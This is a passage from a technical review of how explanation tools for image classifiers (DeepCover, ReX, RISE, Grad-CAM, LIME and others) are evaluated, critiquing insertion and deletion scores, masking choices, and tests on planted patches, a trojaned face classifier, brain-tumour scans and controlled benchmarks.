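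Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small pixel sets could indicate overfitting, and that networks like Inception need large ones because they cope less well with masked images. Size would then partly measure how well a network tolerates masking. Kelly and colleagues also doubt that very small sets explain much to a person. The overinterpretation experiments support this doubt, since pixels that people can't interpret may be enough for a network. Chockler and colleagues write that ReX's explanations are already so small that shrinking them further would not be useful. If so, size no longer helps in comparing ReX with later methods.

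### Why deletion stays high

GradientSHAP had the lowest deletion area in 11 of the 12 combinations and ReX in none, although GradientSHAP's sufficient sets were several times as large as ReX's on the ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues respond that deletion is not a sound measure of quality. They point to a photograph of a starfish with an insertion area of 0.97 and a deletion area of 0.32. ReX's map has four peaks, each of which yields its own explanation, so the label persists until deletion has removed all four. A photograph of a bison, whose map has a single peak, had a deletion area of 0.1.

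Several explanations for one image can keep the area under the deletion curve high. Suppose an image has exactly four sufficient sets of 500 pixels each, with no pixels in common. If a ranking lists one whole set after another, masking pixels in that order changes the label only at the 1,501st pixel, even though every pixel masked by then belongs to a sufficient set.

A low deletion area on such an image can reflect more information about the image, not less. A ranking that started with one pixel from each of the four sets would lose the label after four pixels, and it would need information about all four sets to do so. This contradicts the paper's further claim that a map can score low on such an image only if it carries no information about the other explanations, so that the rest of its order is close to random. The starfish example explains why a good ranking for sufficiency may do badly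 on deletion, but the masked share and deletion still measure whether the top pixels are together necessary.

KernelSHAP's results are better evidence against deletion. When insertion and deletion use the same masking value, a random pixel order gets the same area on both, on average, because each curve passes through random subsets of every size. KernelSHAP's two areas on ImageNet are almost equal for all three networks (0.25 and 0.26, 0.35 and 0.35, and 0.40 and 0.41). Its ranking apparently did little better than chance, perhaps because the default settings sample too few masks for 50,000 pixels, but it still beat ReX, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM on deletion on the ResNet50. Masking scattered pixels damages the whole picture, so the network may stop predicting the label even if none of those pixels is important.

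*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, found the same with leaves. Deleting pixels in a random order gave an area of 0.225, while two versions of Grad-CAM got 0.356 and 0.340. According to the paper, the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so deleting one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. The Grad-CAM maps did score better than the random order on insertion.

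The level of detail in a map also affects both scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours maps that pick out regions sharply, while insertion favours more diffuse maps because they include useful secondary evidence. With a finer grid, the paper's own method improved on deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened on insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. Fine detail could also explain why the gradient-based maps in the ReX results won on deletion even though they are diffuse, since they score every pixel separately.

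*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two areas by subtracting deletion from insertion, so a random order scores near zero when both use the same masking. In the ImageNet results of the ReX evaluation, the difference is highest for ReX on the ResNet50 (0.77), LIME on the vision transformer (0.56) and NoiseTunnel on ConvNext (0.58). The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the two areas directly, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on them. High scores for these methods mainly show that the optimisation worked, much as a small size does for ReX.

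### The choice of masking value

All four measures need a replacement for the hidden pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 replacements, including fixed colours, noise and local averages, on a ResNet50 and more than 15 explanation methods. The ranking of the methods on deletion varied so much with the replacement that a researcher could choose one that favoured a particular method. The ranking on insertion varied much less.

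Picard and colleagues show that even for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results, the pixels that matter most depend on how they are masked. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting A to zero lowers the total by 0.3, and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.9, so B matters more. If random noise is added to the pixels instead, the effect depends only on the weight, so A matters three times as much as B. Picard and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, RISE and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best deletion score under zero masking, while different methods are best under noise.

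Insertion scores are steady because insertion starts from a blank or nearly blank image and gives a high score to any ranking that quickly turns it into something the network recognises, whatever the mask. About 80% of the insertion area comes from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion area comes from images fairly close to it. ReX searches for pixels that make a masked image recognisable, so its insertion scores are stronger evidence of how the network responds to fragments on a masked background than of how it responds to the photograph.

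Picard and colleagues propose generating a mask for each network, an image that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This mask removed information more effectively than fixed masks while staying closer to the training data. Generating it requires access to the network's internals, so a black-box user would need the owner to supply it.

### Explanations judged by eye

Sun and colleagues also looked at individual explanations and found that most of those for Xception, one of the more accurate ImageNet networks at the time, matched their intuition and contained little background. One exception in the 2020 paper is a photograph labelled "cowboy hat", for which DeepCover's explanation is a face.

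None of the four measures would flag this explanation, which could be small and have an excellent insertion curve. It is still one of the more useful results in the paper. The face was enough for "cowboy hat" on a masked background, probably because people in the training photographs were wearing the hats. The hat might also be enough, so a user who wanted to find out whether the network needs the face would have to mask the face and leave the hat visible.

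In 2019, Sun and colleagues also trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its decisions after each round of training. For a picture of a cat, the explanation moved towards the animal during training. For an airplane, it drifted after the tenth round towards pixels that a person might not connect with the label. They repeated the runs several times to rule out random masking as the cause, and suggested that developers could stop training once the explanations agree with intuition.

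The drift is a good reason to inspect a network more closely, but using it to decide when to stop training would be risky. Sun and colleagues show only a few selected images, without the network's accuracy at each stage, so in the airplane example the network could equally have learned something useful about the sky. A developer who stops training when the pictures look right is also choosing the network by the intuition that the explanations were supposed to test.

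## Testing against images with a known answer

Checking whether a network that outputs "cowboy hat" is responding to the face requires images for which the right answer is known in advance. Neither the size of an explanation nor its insertion curve can settle the question. To get such images, a researcher can plant something in the picture and record where it is, or have a person outline the object. Researchers have tested DeepCover and its successors in both ways.

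Most of these tests use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the explanation and the annotated region, divided by the total area they cover together. An exact match scores 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0. Researchers usually count an explanation as a hit if its IoU passes a threshold, most often 0.5.

### A red panda in a thousand photographs

Sun and colleagues built the first such test for DeepCover in 2020. They pasted a piece of a red panda photograph onto ImageNet pictures to make 1,000 composite images that a network labels "red panda". They named the set Chimera, and the 2021 papers call it "Roaming Panda". Since the picture underneath shows something else, the patch must be responsible for the label, and a good ranking should put its pixels first. These are the shares of images in which each tool's top-ranked pixels matched the patch:

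| IoU threshold | DeepCover | RISE | Extremal | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 54.9% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives only the results at the 0.5 threshold, where DeepCover leads Extremal by six percentage points. With 1,000 images, that lead is about three standard errors, so chance in the selection of background images is unlikely to explain it. But the ranking depends on the threshold, and at 0.7 RISE finds the patch more than twice as often as DeepCover.

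DeepCover's IoU is between 0.6 and 0.7 for 45% of the images and below 0.5 for only 23%. RISE's is below 0.5 for 44% of the images, but RISE does very well on a quarter of them. DeepCover is therefore more dependable for finding roughly where the panda is, though RISE more often gets its exact extent right.

Grad-CAM's zeros seem more likely to come from a problem with the set-up, such as an unsuitable layer or a badly scaled map, than from a complete failure of the method. Its map is coarse, which reduces overlap, but a working tool should still get an IoU of 0.5 on at least a few of 1,000 images. Grad-CAM was also among the better tools at finding objects with a ResNet50 in the 2026 evaluation of ReX.

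In March 2021, Chockler and colleagues ran their new causal tool, CET, on the same images. It found the patch in 72.3% of them at the 0.5 threshold, behind DeepCover and less than one standard error ahead of Extremal. In the version published later that year, which added several more tools to the comparison, they put the causal method in a "(very close) third place". Neither paper supports the claim that ranking by responsibility finds an unobstructed object better than statistical fault localisation does.

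The test is narrow because every image has the same label and the same kind of patch, so the 1,000 images show one target against different backgrounds. A network may recognise red pandas by a compact, high-contrast face, which would suit some tools better than a class it recognises by texture or by several separate parts. A pasted patch also has an artificial border and no connection to its surroundings. In a real photograph, leaves and branches may support the label, and the test does not show how well the tools handle that.

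The way the patch was cut out also affects the test, because the network may not need all of it. If the patch includes an ear and some fur that the network ignores, a ranking that correctly places those pixels low gets a lower score. The composite images show only that something inside the patch produces the label, not that every pixel in it contributes.

### Choosing how many pixels to count

A ranking orders all the pixels, so the tester must choose how many of the top-ranked pixels to compare with the patch. Sun and colleagues varied this cut-off, which they called π, from 1% to 100% of the image.

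Most cut-offs in that range cannot produce a hit. If the patch covers 10% of the image and the cut-off is 4%, the IoU is at most 0.4, even if every selected pixel is inside the patch. If the cut-off is 25%, the IoU is also at most 0.4, because at least 15% of the image is wrongly included. Only cut-offs between 5% and 20% can reach an IoU of 0.5. A success rate of 76.7% must therefore come from cut-offs close to the size of the patch.

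This makes the test easier than the task a user faces, since an ordinary photograph has no patch to set the cut-off by. If all the patches are about the same size and one cut-off is used for the whole set, the advantage is modest and about the same for every tool. Picking the best cut-off for each image separately would give a larger advantage, especially to the tools whose scores are hardest to threshold.

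With the cut-off equal to the size of the patch, an IoU of 0.5 requires two thirds of the selected pixels to lie in the patch, 0.6 requires three quarters, and 0.7 requires about 82%. DeepCover's steep fall between 0.6 and 0.7 would mean that typically between 75% and 82% of its top pixels lay in the patch. Noise from the random masks could account for many of the top pixels outside it.

The Chimera test uses a chosen cut-off, so it does not evaluate the pixel set that greedy extraction builds. The test supports the claim that DeepCover ranks pixels well, but it does not show whether the explanation a user receives is good.

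### Why a minimal explanation fails

Scoring the extracted set by IoU would not have solved the problem, because a minimal set is supposed to leave out most of the object. Take a patch that covers 10% of the image and four possible explanations. The table also gives the Dice coefficient, which is a little more lenient than IoU:

| Explanation | IoU | Dice | Share of explanation inside patch |
|---|---|---|---|
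| The whole patch and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4% of the image, all inside the patch | 0.40 | 0.57 | 100% |
| 18% of the image, including the whole patch | 0.56 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 10% of the image, half of it inside the patch | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |

Suppose the 4% set is sufficient for "red panda". It contains no background and meets DeepCover's definition of an explanation, but it counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5. The 18% set counts as a hit, although nearly half of it is background.

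A set that lies entirely inside the patch has an IoU equal to its size divided by the size of the patch. It falls below the 0.5 threshold whenever the network can recognise the object from less than half of its pixels. ReX's sufficient sets average about 3% of the image on a ResNet50, so a set of that size would fail on any object that covers more than about 6% of the image, even if it were perfectly placed.

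The two main results reported for DeepCover in 2020 use different standards. The size comparison treats smaller explanations as better, while the panda test gives higher scores for covering the whole animal. DeepCover could do well on both only because the panda test uses a chosen number of top-ranked pixels instead of the extracted set. One can consistently want a ranking that covers the object and a subset that does not, but a good score on one test is only weak evidence of a good score on the other.

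The last column gives the share of the explanation that lies inside the patch. This measure does not penalise small sets, but it can score them too highly, since a single pixel in the panda's fur gets 100%. This matters less for DeepCover and ReX, whose sets also have to restore the label.

### A trigger hidden in a face

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues tested DeepCover on a trojaned face classifier. A trojaned network is one that an attacker has retrained to output a chosen label whenever a small mark, the trigger, appears in the picture, and to work normally otherwise. Sun and colleagues checked whether DeepCover's top-ranked pixels coincided with the trigger. Using the top 8% of the pixels, DeepCover located 80% of the triggers at an IoU of 0.5.

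A face with the trigger is a better test of an explanation than the panda, because the attacker trained the network to depend on the trigger, and the same face gets a different label without it. A person asked why the network gave its answer would probably point to the eyes or mouth, so a tool that only highlights what people find important would fail.

The cut-off again helps. With 8% of the pixels selected, an IoU of 0.5 is possible only if the trigger covers between 4% and 16% of the image. Someone looking for an unknown trigger does not know its size, so they would have to guess the cut-off. Greedy extraction does not need that guess, but it may stop after collecting only part of the trigger, because that part could be enough to restore the label.

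A trigger is also unusually easy to locate. It is compact, and the attacker has trained the network to respond to it strongly whatever else is in the picture. Hiding the trigger should remove the label, and showing it should nearly always restore the label, which is close to the single-bug case that the theory of fault localisation was developed for. Most photographs contain several overlapping groups of useful pixels, so 80% is a reasonable estimate of how DeepCover performs when the evidence is concentrated in one place, but is probably too optimistic for other images.

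### Patches that an explanation should avoid

To test explanations of partly hidden objects, Chockler and colleagues covered part of each object in a set of ImageNet photographs and recorded which pixels they had covered. They called the set "Photo Bombing", later "Photobombing". The recorded pixels show the covering patch rather than the object, so a good explanation should avoid them.

More than 60% of CET's explanations did not touch the patch. RISE came second, almost 20 percentage points behind. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than those of RISE but overlapped the patches much more, so a small explanation can still be in the wrong place. This is one of the clearest results against the statistical ranking.

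In the published version, Chockler and colleagues write that the causal method's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the patches more. This cannot be right if the causal method also had the least overlap of any tool. The March version has the same sentence with DeepCover as the subject, which fits the other results. The error probably came from renaming the tools between versions.

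The published version also reports results for MS-COCO photographs in which something really does block the object. The causal method's explanations averaged less than 13% of the image, and DeepCover's averaged 37.8%. These images have no known answer, so size had to be used as a proxy for quality, but the difference is much larger than any that the two rankings showed on unobstructed objects. Chockler and colleagues also repeated the Photobombing test with masking colours from black to white, and the average overlap changed by less than 4%. This is reassuring for this measure and this tool, but it does not show that the same pixels were selected each time, since two quite different sets can both avoid the patch.

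In the 2026 evaluation of ReX, Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each tool's sufficient set lay outside the black Photobombing patches:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| KernelSHAP | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| LRP | 91% | – | – |
| LIME | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| RISE | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| NoiseTunnel | 87% | 88% | 88% |
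| GradientSHAP | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 85% | 92% | 87% |

The high percentages for every tool need a baseline, because the patch is small and even randomly selected pixels would lie mostly outside it. KernelSHAP provides a rough one, since its ranking was apparently close to random. It scores almost exactly 92% on all three networks, so the patches probably cover about 8% of the image.

Most of the tools do worse than that random baseline. The patches sit on top of the object, so a tool that locates the object only roughly will include more of the patch than a random selection would. Only ReX is clearly better than random, with about 3% of its pixel set inside the patch on the ResNet50, compared with 8% expected by chance. This comparison supports ReX more strongly than the raw percentages alone do.

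The black patches may make the test easier for every tool that masks pixels. If the masking value were also black, masking a pixel in a patch would not change the image, so that pixel could never affect the label. ReX's usual masking value is often a grey, so the help is probably only partial. A set with patches of varied colours and textures would be a harder test. DeepCover was not among the tools tested in 2026, so its poor result from 2021 is still its latest.

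### Outlines drawn by people

Planted patches are artificial, but many collections of ordinary photographs include outlines or boxes that people have drawn around the objects. In 2020, Sun and colleagues used such boxes for weakly supervised object localisation, which means finding an object using a network trained only on labels, without boxes. They report that DeepCover did better than the other tools on this task too.

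A box only crudely approximates an object's shape. An oval object that touches all four sides fills only 79% of its box, so an explanation that matched the object exactly would have an IoU of 0.79. A pencil lying diagonally might fill a tenth of its box, and an exact match would then count as a complete miss. Background pixels in the corners of the box, however, count as correct.

The outlines in VOC2012 and ECSSD follow the object's shape. In 2026, Chockler and colleagues measured the share of each sufficient set that lay inside them:

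| Tool | VOC, ResNet50 | VOC, ViT | VOC, ConvNext | ECSSD, ResNet50 | ECSSD, ViT | ECSSD, ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 64% | 55% | 63% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 32% | 17% | 33% | 67% | 25% | 68% |
| LIME | 30% | 26% | 30% | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| NoiseTunnel | 32% | 23% | 36% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| GradientSHAP | 29% | 23% | 33% | 54% | 41% | 57% |
| RISE | 29% | 24% | 29% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
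| Integrated Gradients | 22% | 19% | 20% | 42% | 34% | 36% |
| LRP | 21% | – | – | 34% | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 16% | 17% | 17% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

On VOC, ReX is far ahead with every network. On ECSSD it never comes first. Grad-CAM and LIME beat it with the ResNet50, LIME beats it with the vision transformer, and three tools beat it with ConvNext. The paper's general statement that ReX outperforms the other tools on overlap with irrelevant parts of the image is therefore true of VOC and Photobombing but not of ECSSD. (Its text gives LIME's lead with the transformer as 0.73 to 0.72, but those are the insertion areas. The shares inside the outline are 0.55 and 0.53.)

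KernelSHAP's score again serves as an estimate of chance, about 16% on VOC and 24% on ECSSD. With the ResNet50, Grad-CAM scores twice chance on VOC and 2.7 times chance on ECSSD, but ReX oddly drops from 3.9 times chance on VOC to 2.5 times on ECSSD. VOC photographs often contain several objects, which should make the task harder for all the tools, so this does not obviously explain the difference. Anyone who wants to rely on ReX's lead on VOC should first check that every tool's explanation was compared with the same outlines.

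Which method does better also depends on the measure. With the ResNet50 on ECSSD, ReX's sets average 4.2% of the image and Grad-CAM's 8.4%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that stray pixels make up about 1.6% of the image in ReX's sets and 2.8% in Grad-CAM's, so ReX includes less background in absolute terms, as Chockler and colleagues point out. But if objects cover about 24% of the image, the same figures imply an IoU of roughly 0.1 for ReX and 0.2 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM would then appear twice as good, although both would fall short of a 0.5 threshold on the average image.

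### Tumours and eyeballs

Medical images suit this kind of test because a specialist can mark the diseased area. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared ReX with four other tools on brain scans from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of tumour. A radiologist had outlined the tumour in each slice, and a network based on ResNet50 labelled the slices "tumor" or "no tumor". The network missed 118 of the 1,370 slices with a tumour, and Blake and colleagues explained its labels for the rest.

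They were not satisfied with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for any explanation that misses the tumour, whether by a few pixels or by the width of the head. So they defined a penalised version:

PDC = (d + r + Dice)/3

Here r is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, and d measures how close their centres are, from 0 when they are as far apart as possible to 1 when they coincide. (The accompanying text reverses the ends of this scale.) The user can adjust r to penalise explanations that are too small or too large more heavily, but those settings were neutral in the experiment. If an explanation has several pieces, the score is the average over the pieces.

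| Tool | Separate pieces | Dice | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

ReX scores best on all three measures, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals. But its scores are modest in absolute terms. Its average Dice coefficient of 0.42 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.27, and even an image one standard deviation above that average, at 0.62, would have an IoU below 0.5.

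PDC is too lenient to interpret on its own. A region of exactly the tumour's size that does not touch the tumour, and whose centre is half the maximum possible distance from the tumour's, scores (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. This is more than the average of every tool except ReX. A sufficient set that lies entirely inside the tumour, covers 40% of it and shares its centre scores 0.66, so PDC still penalises minimality, though less than a strict IoU threshold does.

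The number of pieces partly reflects how Blake and colleagues extracted the explanations. For Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP they used greedy extraction, which can take pixels from anywhere in the image. ReX placed a square over the area of highest responsibility and moved or resized it until the pixels inside were enough for the classification. A search within one square tends to produce one piece. It also leaves straight edges where the square already held enough pixels and cut off the rest of a tumour. Running the same search on Grad-CAM's ranking would show how much of ReX's lead comes from its own ranking.

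RISE's explanations often included the front of the head, a failure that is informative about masking in general. With the settings Blake and colleagues used, each mask hid only about 10% of the scan, and 77% of the masked scans were still labelled "tumor". They had also fixed the random seed, so every scan got the same masks, which almost never hid the front of the head. Since RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, a region that is nearly always visible gets too high a score.

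Blake and colleagues blame the imbalance between surviving and changed labels, citing the same rule of thumb from software testing that led to DeepCover's feedback rule. That feedback rule would have masked more of each scan, and dividing by the actual counts, as Tarantula does, would have removed the advantage of pixels that the masks happened to miss. DeepCover might therefore have avoided this mistake, but it was not in the comparison.

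The network wrongly treated eyeballs as a sign of cancer, perhaps because they have sharp edges like tumours. ReX's explanations sometimes included the eyeballs. Blake and colleagues had argued that the network had to rely on the tumour's brighter pixels, since it was given single slices and not whole brains. The eyeball error shows that this assumption was unsafe, even for a network with a test accuracy of about 91%.

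So an explanation at the front of the head could be correct, or it could be an error by the tool. It is correct, and has exposed a dangerous fault in the network, if it consists of an eyeball and the network does respond to eyeballs. It is an error if it is there because the random masks never reached that part of the scan. Both get a Dice coefficient of 0 against the radiologist's outline.

### Where the object is and what the network used

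An explanation is supposed to show what the network used, but tests with human annotations compare it with an outline of where the object is. This comparison is reasonable only if the network relies on the object and nothing else.

Two networks might both label a photograph "giant panda", one because of the animal and the other because of the bamboo. A tool that explained both networks correctly would pass an annotation test on the first and fail it on the second. A program that outlined the most prominent object in every picture, without running either network, would pass both times. So high overlap with the annotated outline is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct explanation.

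This may also affect real comparisons. LIME first divides the image into segments that follow visible edges, and Blake and colleagues noticed that this sometimes made it trace the contours of irregular tumours. Tracing a contour increases LIME's overlap with a human outline whether or not the network uses the contour. ECSSD suits such a tool particularly well because it is a collection of images for finding the most prominent object in a picture.

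Annotations can still help compare tools on the same network. If one tool's pixel sets lie on the object much more often than another's, and both tools' sets restore the label, the simplest explanation is usually that the network uses the object and the first tool is more precise. This inference gets weaker as the difference shrinks, and it fails for a faulty network, where an explanation is most useful.

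A stricter kind of benchmark controls what the network relies on. BAM, which Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim released in 2019, consists of cut-out objects, such as dogs, pasted onto photographs of scenes, such as bamboo forests. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene on the same pictures. If an explanation tool reflects what each network uses, it should give the dog's pixels more weight for the first network than for the second. A program that only finds dogs would fail this test because it would produce the same map for both networks.

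CLEVR-XAI, published in 2022 by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes with questions, such as what colour a particular cube is. The program that draws each scene records which objects determine the answer. The network has to use those objects to answer reliably, because nothing else in the scene reveals the answer.

FunnyBirds, by Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth (2023), uses artificial birds assembled from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The experimenter can redraw a bird without its beak, measure how much the network's output changes, and compare that change with the importance a tool gave the beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles the training data, unlike a photograph covered in black pixels.

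These benchmarks have limits too. A network trained to name the dog must use something about the dog, but that may be only the ears, so a sufficient set should still be scored by the share of its pixels that lie on the dog rather than by IoU. Artificial birds and cubes are also simpler than photographs, and a tool may do well on them because the evidence comes in a few distinct parts.

The evaluations of DeepCover in 2020, the causal tool in 2021, and ReX in *MRxaI* and the 2026 paper did not use a benchmark of this kind. Among the image tests, the trojaned face classifier comes closest, because training created the dependence that DeepCover then had to find. The tests of B-ReX control the answer completely, but they use Boolean formulas instead of images. Either tool could easily be run on BAM, since both need only the label of each masked image. DeepCover would need 2,000 queries to each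 of the two networks for every picture, and the results would show directly whether its ranking changes when the network relies on different parts of the picture.
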